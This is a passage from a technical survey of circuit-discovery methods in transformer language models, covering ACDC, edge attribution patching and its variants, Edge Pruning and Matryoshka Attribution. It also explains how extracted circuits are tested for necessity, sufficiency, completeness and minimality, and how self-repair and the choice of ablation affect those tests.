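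To remove an edge from A to B, all of these methods usually send B the output A produced on the counterfactual prompt, while other components still receive A's current output. Their results therefore depend on the counterfactual as much as those of path patching do.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023 to automate the patching experiments that earlier researchers had run by hand. It compares a subgraph H with the full model G by their KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

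D(G‖H) = Σ_y p_G(y) log(p_G(y) / p_H(y))

Here y runs over the possible next tokens, and p_G and p_H are the probabilities that the model and the subgraph give them. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. ACDC averages it over the prompts and proceeds as follows:

1. Store the model's activations on the counterfactual prompts, and start with H equal to the full graph.
2. Take the components in order, from the output back to the input.
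3. Remove one of the edges into the current component and recalculate the divergence.
4. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the component's other edges, then move on to the next component.

ACDC tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals, so it partly accounts for how edges interact. If removing one edge makes another more important, the later test can detect this. But ACDC never reconsiders a removal, and τ limits each rise in divergence but not the total. If τ is 0.01 and 30,000 removals each add 0.001, every removal passes the test, yet the final divergence is 30. It is therefore important to measure the finished circuit as a whole.

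In the greater-than run that kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, ACDC used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years instead of KL divergence. All 68 edges belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But the version of that circuit used for comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

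With a lower threshold, ACDC finds more of a known circuit but also keeps edges outside it. For IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a graph with nine heads, all among the 26 in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. A threshold of 0.00398 kept 443 edges. The larger graph included connections between the Negative Name Movers, which the smaller one lacked, but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the published circuit. It's hard to tell whether these extra heads are mistakes or parts that the manual search missed.

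ACDC's automated search improved on the manual one for a four-layer model that completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. Earlier researchers had listed eight heads for this task and later added a ninth, head 1.0, to improve performance. ACDC also found head 1.0 and showed where it connects to the others. It left out three of the original eight, two of which did not matter for these prompts. However, it could not show that head 1.4 has different functions at two positions, because the component graph merges positions.

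### What changes ACDC's result

The order of the tests can matter when two edges do the same job. Suppose a component computes

f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1)

and both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Either input alone is enough to give 1, so this works like a logical OR. If ACDC tests a first, removing it changes nothing, so it drops a. Removing b would then change the output from 1 to 0, so it keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. When Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer containing such a gate, ACDC recovered one of the two inputs. On the induction task, they also got better results by testing the heads within each layer in increasing order of their index.

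The output measure affects which components the search can find. Removing a Negative Name Mover head raises the logit difference, so a search that keeps only components whose removal lowers it will discard that head. Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which a search based on logit difference kept these heads. A search based on KL divergence can find them because KL divergence is sensitive to changes in either direction.

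Requiring the circuit to match the model's logit difference is a possible fix, but it was unstable. In one run on IOI, the logit difference of the shrinking graph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Whenever it was above the model's value, removing a useful edge brought it closer, so the search discarded edges that it would have kept at other times.

The type of ablation had the clearest effect on models compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into transformer weights. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues used two such models, one that outputs the proportion of x's so far in a list (10 edges in its circuit) and one that reverses a list (15 edges). The table shows how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from other edges, measured by the area under the ROC curve. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing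 scores about 0.5.

| Task | KL, counterfactual values | KL, zeros | Task measure, counterfactual values | Task measure, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | **0.853** | 0.701 | 0.461 | 0.491 |
| IOI | **0.869** | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| Tracr, proportion | – | – | 0.679 | **1.000** |
| Tracr, reverse | – | – | 0.200 | **1.000** |

For the two language tasks, counterfactual values with KL divergence worked best. For the Tracr models, which output lists rather than probabilities, only using zeros as the values recovered the circuits exactly.

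Counterfactual values can fail here partly because some Tracr components read only a token's position, which does not change when another list replaces the original. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the positions in the counterfactuals, but ACDC still didn't recover the full circuits. Zeros probably work well in these models because the compiler gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, where zero means nothing has been written. In an ordinary language model, zeros may be unlike anything a component normally outputs, so the damage may come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Perfect recovery of a Tracr circuit is therefore a useful check on the software and the search, but weak evidence that the same settings will work on language models.

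### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by estimating all the effects together. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), builds on an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed. If we treat the output measure L as a straight line near the original activation, the effect of patching an edge from component u to component v is roughly

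score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to v's input. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the original prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run one backward pass from L on the original prompt, which gives the gradient at every component's input.
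4. Calculate the score of each edge, average over the prompts, and keep the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

This is fast because all edges out of u use the same difference, and all edges into v use the same gradient. In GPT-2 Small, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to calculate all 32,491 scores.

L can't be the KL divergence from the original model, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched original prompt. Its gradient there is also zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used measures such as logit difference instead.

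The estimates can be quite inaccurate. On the Python documentation task, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the true patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. For the most extreme edge, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original to its counterfactual value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a linear estimate from the starting point was too large.

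EAP only estimates the effects that ACDC measures, yet it matched hand-traced circuits better on two of three tasks. One likely reason is that finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking of edges, not accurate effect sizes. Another is that the hand-traced circuits are imperfect, so closer agreement with them may not mean a better circuit.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A straight-line estimate fails badly when a function saturates, meaning that it stops responding once its input is large enough. Take an edge with activation e and an output of min(e, 1):

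| Activation, original → counterfactual | True change in output | Slope at the original | EAP estimate | Average slope over five points | Estimate from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the output is flat at the original activation, so EAP scores the edge at zero even though removing it would eliminate the output. In the second, the output is still rising at the original activation, and EAP extrapolates that slope, so its estimate is four times too large. Averaging the slope over points between the two activations gives a much better estimate in both cases, and the estimate would approach the true change with many more points.

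Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added this averaging, the integrated gradients that ACC++ also uses, to EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where x and x′ are the original and counterfactual embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m. Blending the inputs moves every edge at once, so a single backward pass per blend still covers the whole graph. Five blends were enough in practice. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the gradient is no longer zero when the input is a blend.

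Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, judging circuits by faithfulness instead of overlap with known circuits. The methods differed most on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. On agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had selected many heads with no selected edges leading into them, which therefore carried no information about the original prompt. Removing these disconnected parts left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. The other methods gave a high score to an edge the circuit needed, from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

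EAP-IG still has approximation error. On IOI, measured by logit difference, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on true patching effects soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates also weren't consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the true effects, and its ranking agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges, but not over the whole graph. The improvement over EAP seems to come from a few critical edges.

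Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that EAP-IG's average gives each blend equal weight, even if the component's output changes much more between some blends than others. Suppose an edge's activation in the first example stays near 0 for most of the blending and jumps to 2 at the end. The slope is 1 almost throughout, so EAP-IG would estimate a change of nearly −2 instead of −1. An older method called conductance avoids this error by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation at that step. If the activation changes steadily, the two methods give similar results.

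EAP-IG has nonetheless become a common tool. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for example, uses it to find which circuit to change when editing a model's knowledge.

### RelP

Instead of averaging gradients over several inputs, researchers can change the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept EAP's difference in activations but replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its parts. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as EAP. The main rules are:

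| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the scaling factor as a constant |
| Activation function, such as GELU | Treat the factor that multiplies the input as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two signals, as in gated MLPs | Halve the gradient |

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = −0.75, GELU's slope is almost exactly zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns the input almost no effect. RelP replaces the slope with Φ(−0.75), which is 0.23. If the counterfactual input is 2, the true change in the output is 2.12, the gradient estimate is about 0, and the RelP estimate is 0.62. RelP's estimate is still far too low, but it shows that the input matters.

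The halving rule prevents double counting. If a component squares its input, an input of 3 gives an output of 9. The gradient is 6, so multiplying it by the input gives 18, because the input enters the product twice and each appearance gets credit for the full output. Halving the gradient to 3 gives 9, which matches the output.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP's gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They scored whole components, not edges.

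In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues applied RelP to individual MLP neurons and the edges between them. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and RelP usually did better than integrated gradients while using one backward pass instead of ten. For edges, they blocked the backward pass at any MLPs between the two neurons, so the score measured only the direct effect. This is similar to freezing intermediate components in path patching, and it gave more faithful circuits than letting gradients through those MLPs. For edges between whole heads and MLPs, however, RelP only matched plain EAP on average in their benchmark comparison.

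Like most single-pass scores, RelP assigns no credit to edges into a query or key, because it holds attention weights constant. It would therefore miss the connection from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries.

### When edges interact

EAP, EAP-IG and RelP give each edge its own score, and a circuit usually consists of the edges with the highest scores. This works well if the effect of removing several edges is close to the sum of their separate effects. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive how far that sum is wrong for two edges into the same component:

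I = (joint effect) − (sum of separate effects) ≈ Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes the two removals make to the component's input, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that input. Suppose the output is a × b and removal lowers each input from 1 to 0. Removing either input or both changes the output by −1. The separate effects sum to −2, so I is 1.

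The approximation holds only for small changes. When both inputs to the OR-like function min(a + b, 1) are 1, removing either one changes nothing and removing both changes the output by −1, so I is −1. But the function is flat at that point, so its second derivatives are zero and the formula estimates I as zero.

The same two functions show what each method assumes. The table gives the scores of a and b, supposing that both activations change steadily as EAP-IG blends the inputs:

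| Method | a × b | min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge alone | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| ACDC | Keeps both | Keeps whichever it tests second |
| EAP | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| EAP-IG, many blends | −0.5 and −0.5 | −0.5 and −0.5 |

EAP and single-edge patching miss both substitutes, while ACDC finds one. EAP-IG finds both because, unlike the other methods, it weakens the two inputs together by blending. But its scores are the same in both columns, so they don't distinguish edges that need each other from edges that can replace each other. To distinguish these cases, we would have to remove the edges separately and together.

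Tan and colleagues tried to learn such relationships by training a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, on models with known circuits. They tested it on 16 other models, where it separated circuit edges from the rest with a median area under the ROC curve of 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version that could not pass information between edges. The gain is small, and the models were semi-synthetic. The approach is hard to apply to ordinary language models because training requires correct circuits, which nobody has for them.

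### Edge Pruning

A learned mask deals with interactions more directly, because it adjusts all the edges while they are acting together. Earlier methods had trained masks over whole components. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues gave every edge its own mask value z between 0 and 1 and left the model's weights unchanged. The input to component i is then

input_i = Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j]

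where y_j is what component j currently outputs and ỹ_j is what it output on the counterfactual prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the edge, 0 removes it, and values in between mix the two outputs. Because the mixture changes smoothly, ordinary gradient descent can adjust the masks.

An ordinary residual stream can't support edge masks, because each component needs a different mixture of the earlier components' outputs. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore kept those outputs in a separate list and added them up again at each component's input. This uses more memory but does not change what the full model computes.

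The training loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the full model and the masked model. The other pushes the share of removed edges, s, towards a target t:

penalty = λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The target rises gradually during training. Training adjusts the masks to reduce the total loss and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it, so the penalty grows if too many edges remain.

Most masks also need to end up close to 0 or 1, since a half-removed edge is difficult to interpret. During training, Edge Pruning samples each mask from a distribution with adjustable parameters. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. An initial number below about 0.08 gives a mask of exactly 0, and one above about 0.92 gives exactly 1. After training, Edge Pruning uses a cutoff to set every mask to 0 or 1.

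It was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask for each component, which can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

Edge Pruning had the largest advantage on varied data. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, it removed 98.8 percent of the edges and matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with 96.8 percent removed, so its circuit had about 2.65 times fewer edges. The methods were much closer when all the IOI sentences came from one template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges separately is a good enough approximation on such simple tasks.

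Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits exactly, using zero ablation as ACDC had, but it took some tuning. The proportion model needed 720 training steps. The list-reversing model needed 6,000, and it was easy to make its penalty too weak or too strong. Researchers can check their settings against a known circuit, but on an ordinary language model they have to rely on other tests.

The largest demonstration was on CodeLlama-13B. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues extracted one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples:

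| Graph | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Worked-examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges and is almost as accurate as the full model on its own type of prompt. The 653 shared edges also do fairly well on both types of prompt, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both. However, each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a tenth of its own prompts. Because the only possible answers are "True" and "False", this is a larger difference than the accuracies suggest.

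A circuit with a thousand edges is also hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small part of it. In that part, head 8.16 attends from an operator such as "and" to the token before it, and head 10.24 attends from the next operand back to the operator. They suggest that the two heads help evaluate the expression, but they did not test this with interventions.

Training edge masks together does not guarantee that a circuit includes everything the model uses. If two edges are substitutes, keeping both increases the penalty but barely improves the circuit's match to the full model. In GPT-2 Small, edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to its circuit. Removing some other edges changed the circuit's output but not the model's, probably because the full model had backups that the circuit lacked.

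### Matryoshka Attribution

Edge Pruning produces a circuit of one size. To compare sizes, a researcher has to train again with a different target, and a larger circuit may not contain a smaller one. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a method that learns a single ranking that works for every size. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like the Russian nesting dolls the method is named after.

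Each component or edge has a score, and all scores start at zero. Every training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random size k between 1 and one less than the number of edges.
2. Find a number c such that the masks σ(score + c) add up to k, where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model with each edge mixed between its current and counterfactual values according to its mask.
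4. Calculate the loss on the original prompt's answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

After training, the circuit of size k consists of the k edges with the highest scores. For four edges with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the masks would be:

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

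The masks in each column add up to k, the chosen size, so the method needs no sparsity penalty. As k increases, every mask grows but their order stays the same. The method also avoids the random mask values of Edge Pruning, which makes it simpler to tune.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that a single step of training with plain gradient descent gives, on average over k, the same scores as a form of integrated gradients. All the masks are equal during that step, so the model moves evenly between its original and counterfactual activations. In later steps the scores differ, so the method measures each edge's gradient while low-ranked edges are mostly switched off, which is closer to the conditions in the final circuit. The scores therefore come to reflect interactions between edges, although the method tries only masks that follow its current ranking, not every combination of edges.

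Using a single ranking also assumes that the best small circuits are contained in the best larger ones. Suppose edge A alone reproduces 60 percent of a behaviour, while B and C reproduce all of it together but none of it separately. The best circuit with one edge is A, and the best with two is B and C. No single ranking can give both, because a ranking that puts A first also includes A in its two-edge circuit.

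The choice of sizes affects that compromise. If k is equally likely to take any value, only about 1 percent of training steps on GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges would use a circuit of 325 edges or fewer, the sizes that people can most easily study. What is learned at larger sizes carries over through the shared ranking, but someone who wants only a very small circuit might do better to sample small values of k more often.

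On the shared benchmark where the method ranks first, Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference rather than match the full model's. Its average score there is 5.6, while a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. These circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, and they probably leave out components that lower the logit difference, such as the Negative Name Movers. Maximising the logit difference is useful for finding the edges that can produce a behaviour. Training the ranking with KL divergence, as Edge Pruning does, would make more sense for explaining how strongly the model shows that behaviour.

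## Testing an extracted circuit

An extraction method returns a circuit even when the model spreads the behaviour over most of its components, so every result needs testing. The tests below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to pass, and each supports a different claim. They all need new prompts, because a circuit can fit quirks of the prompts used to extract it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, selects sets of heads on one sample of prompts and tests them on another.

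### Necessity

The first test is to ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact and measure how much the behaviour weakens. Removing almost any edges does some damage, so we also need to measure the effect of removing others. The usual control is a random set with the same number of edges, which is easy to beat. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100, so the test couldn't separate good circuits from mediocre ones.

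The control Manvi and Tajreen used for their backward walk has another weakness, because random edges hold much less attention than extracted ones. They did not measure how much of the difference in damage this explains.

When an ablation removes an edge and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one, the rescaling could explain much of the measured effect. If a head gives an edge a weight of 0.02, removing the edge raises the other weights by about 2 percent. If the weight is 0.9, removing it multiplies the others by ten, and the head's output then comes entirely from positions that together used to receive a tenth of its attention. This can disrupt the model even if the edge carried nothing relevant to the answer.

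A control with the same number of edges and the same total attention would be fairer, but the total can still hide a difference. A total of 30 could come from 30 places where a head loses all its attention, or from 600 places where a head loses 5 percent. A better control would match the removal place by place:

1. For each head and position that loses edges, record how many edges it loses and their total weight.
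2. In the same layer, pick at random another head and position where removing the same number of edges outside the circuit takes away about the same weight.
3. Build at least 100 control sets this way, and report the share of them that do less damage than the circuit.
4. Repeat with controls matched by the length of the vectors that the edges add, because edges to attention sinks have large weights but carry little.

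Some edges will have no match, because the extraction took the strongest ones. Leaving those edges out of both sets and reporting how many were omitted is better than accepting weaker substitutes.

It is practical to match control sets on more than size. To choose controls for the three Name Movers in the IOI circuit, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*) sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets most similar to the Name Movers in depth, in how much their removal reduced task performance and in how far it shifted the model's output.

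A circuit that passes a well-matched test contains something the model needs for the behaviour. It may also include many unnecessary edges and omit some necessary ones.

The result also depends on where the random edges come from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers: those for induction, IOI, greater-than and the Python documentation task. They compared each with 100 random circuits and required evidence, at the 5 percent significance level, that removing it did more damage than removing at least 90 percent of such circuits. To pass, a circuit had to do more damage than at least 96 of the 100. All four passed when the random edges came from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they could also come from the circuit itself.

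They also found that ablating the circuits for IOI and greater-than did more damage than ablating the whole model when they used counterfactual values, but not when they used zeros. This is probably because replacing everything gives the model's normal output on the counterfactual prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts and can give an output unlike either. So a large drop in performance is, on its own, weak evidence of a good circuit.

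### Sufficiency

The second test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.9 for the circuit and −0.5 with everything ablated. Then f = (2.9 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85 percent of the difference between the ablated and the intact model.

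The meaning of a faithfulness score can depend on the baseline m(∅). If the counterfactual swaps the two names, ablating everything changes the logit difference from about 3.5 to about −3.5, which is then the value of m(∅). A circuit that gives both names the same logit has a faithfulness of 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, even though it doesn't favor the right name, so the raw values are worth reporting too.

A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, as happens with Matryoshka Attribution. Mueller and colleagues use separate summary measures for finding components that help the model and for explaining what it does.

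Some researchers instead test sufficiency by running the model on the counterfactual prompt and patching in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this lets information from the original prompt flow through edges outside the circuit. Components outside the circuit also helped produce the patched activations, because those activations come from an intact run. For both reasons, ablating everything outside the circuit is the stricter test.

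Random circuits are a useful control, but they have to consist of complete paths from input to output, because isolated edges carry no information about the prompt. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits this way and found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. These two circuits therefore contain connections that even very large random circuits tend to miss.

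A circuit that passes this test can produce the behaviour with the rest of the model ablated, but the intact model may also use other components to produce it.

### Completeness

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one is missing half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to detect this. It removes the same set of components K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares what is left:

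incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference and C \ K means C without K. A complete circuit should have a small score for every K. In the example, if C is one of the two circuits and K is all of C, then C \ K is empty, but the model still answers correctly with the other circuit, so the score is as large as it can be.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, so researchers can test only some of them. Wang and colleagues first tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as the Name Movers. The scores were small, which suggested that the IOI circuit was complete. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that raised the score most, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's normal logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no clear interpretation.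 The circuit is therefore missing something important, but the test doesn't identify what it is.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and some other heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, while the full 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would favour the simpler circuit, but knocking out random subsets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

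Some papers use "completeness" differently. Arora and colleagues measure it by ablating the circuit and checking that performance falls to m(∅), so the ideal score is 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the word for a similar test of necessity. Arora and colleagues' measure is equivalent to Wang and colleagues' test with only one subset, the whole circuit, so it is much easier to pass.

### Backup heads and self-repair

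Backup heads can make an incomplete circuit look complete. When Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers, the direct contribution of the Backup Name Movers to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it isn't specific to IOI. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also found it in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for many later-layer heads of Pythia-1B on ordinary text, although the repair was usually partial.

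Self-repair makes both the removed head and its backup look less important than they are. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on single components in the intact model can distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become important only after something else has gone:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model, and measure the change in the output.
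2. Remove a known part of the circuit, then ablate the same candidate, and measure the additional change.
3. Rank the candidates by how much larger the second change is than the first.

For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 Small, this takes about 284 runs per prompt. With the Name Movers removed, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the scores from the intact model. With the 16 matched control sets removed instead, the average was 0.40, so the result depended on removing the Name Movers and not just on doing a similar amount of damage.

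Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between how much the circuit and the model each lost without the Name Movers from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. The main limitation is that someone has to choose which part to remove first. Outside the known backups, the ranking also agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation of about 0.12).

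"Backup" may be a misleading name for some of these heads. The Negative Name Movers lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the Name Movers, they have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit by less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in IOI to this effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general comes from components that were already responding to the signal in the intact model. They weakened an important signal gradually instead of deleting it. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise, but in most cases it changed in nearly a straight line. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test fitted this pattern. Most of their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, so the explanation may not be general.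 Under either explanation, ablating a component once can make it look much less important than it is.

### Minimality

The simplest test for unnecessary parts removes each one in turn and checks whether the circuit still works. This test also fails when two parts can substitute for each other, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

Wang and colleagues therefore allow other heads to go first. For each head v, they look for a set K such that removing v after K makes a large difference:

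minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

For most heads, K consisted of the other heads in its class. Every head in the IOI circuit scored at least 1 percent of the model's logit difference, which is a low threshold for some of them.

Shi and colleagues tested single edges against an estimate of how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the output. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the output changed. Repeating this thousands of times gave a reference distribution. An edge counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the output significantly less than removing an edge in the top tenth of that distribution does. Because a circuit has many edges, they divided the 5 percent significance level by the number of edges.

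About 20 percent of the edges in the published IOI circuit and 50 percent of those in the published greater-than circuit can be removed, least important first, without reducing faithfulness. But some of these edges may belong to backups that the model still uses, so pruning a circuit for minimality can make it less complete. It is safer to look for backups before pruning, and to report any edges removed afterwards.

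### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi and colleagues combined this minimality test with two others that compare the circuit with an ideal one. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit scores higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of the prompts. Their independence test checks whether the model's score without the circuit is statistically unrelated to its normal score, as it should be if the circuit contained everything relevant to the task.

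| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results suggest that the tests work when the true circuit is known. The failures are harder to interpret, because the equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, and a pass is more likely with fewer prompts. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss real differences. A confidence interval for faithfulness would usually be more informative than a pass or a fail.

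### How the choice of ablation changes the result

All of these tests depend on how the researcher removes a component. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including the replacement value, whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to do so at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Setting a head's output to zero is the simplest way to remove it, but later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences with three different names. A mean over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit computes. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

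Ahmad and colleagues offer a useful way to compare these values. Let a and a′ be an activation on the original and counterfactual prompts, and m their average. Replacing the activation with v leaves a "dose" of the original signal equal to

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 is the original signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the counterfactual signal. Setting the activation to zero can have very different effects:

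| Original, a | Counterfactual, a′ | Dose after setting to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 11 | 9 | −10 |

Zero ablation removes the signal only in the first case. In the others, it pushes the activation past its counterfactual value, a′. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but can be far from it on a single prompt, especially when a and a′ are similar. Replacing the activation with a′ always gives −1, so it reverses the signal instead of removing it.

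A poor choice of ablation can make the test useless. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the circuit did no better under one type of ablation than a random set of heads, or even no heads at all. Ablating with a mean over matched prompts distinguished the circuit from these baselines, but only when the prompts also used the same pair of labels.

There isn't always one correct ablation method. Miller and colleagues retested the Tracr circuits that searches with counterfactual values had failed to recover. All three search methods they tested recovered the circuits perfectly when they counted as correct only the edges that matter under that kind of ablation. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names.

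Choosing whether to ablate nodes or edges is more straightforward. Keeping a node keeps all its edges to other nodes in the circuit, including edges that the circuit leaves out. Ablating nodes to test a circuit made of edges therefore tests a larger circuit than the one proposed, and can give quite a different score from ablating edges. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges, and specific positions if it specifies positions.

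### Failures hidden by averages

A good average can hide failures on many prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.05, or about 98 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 percent, which average to about 538 percent, so neither method describes either prompt well.

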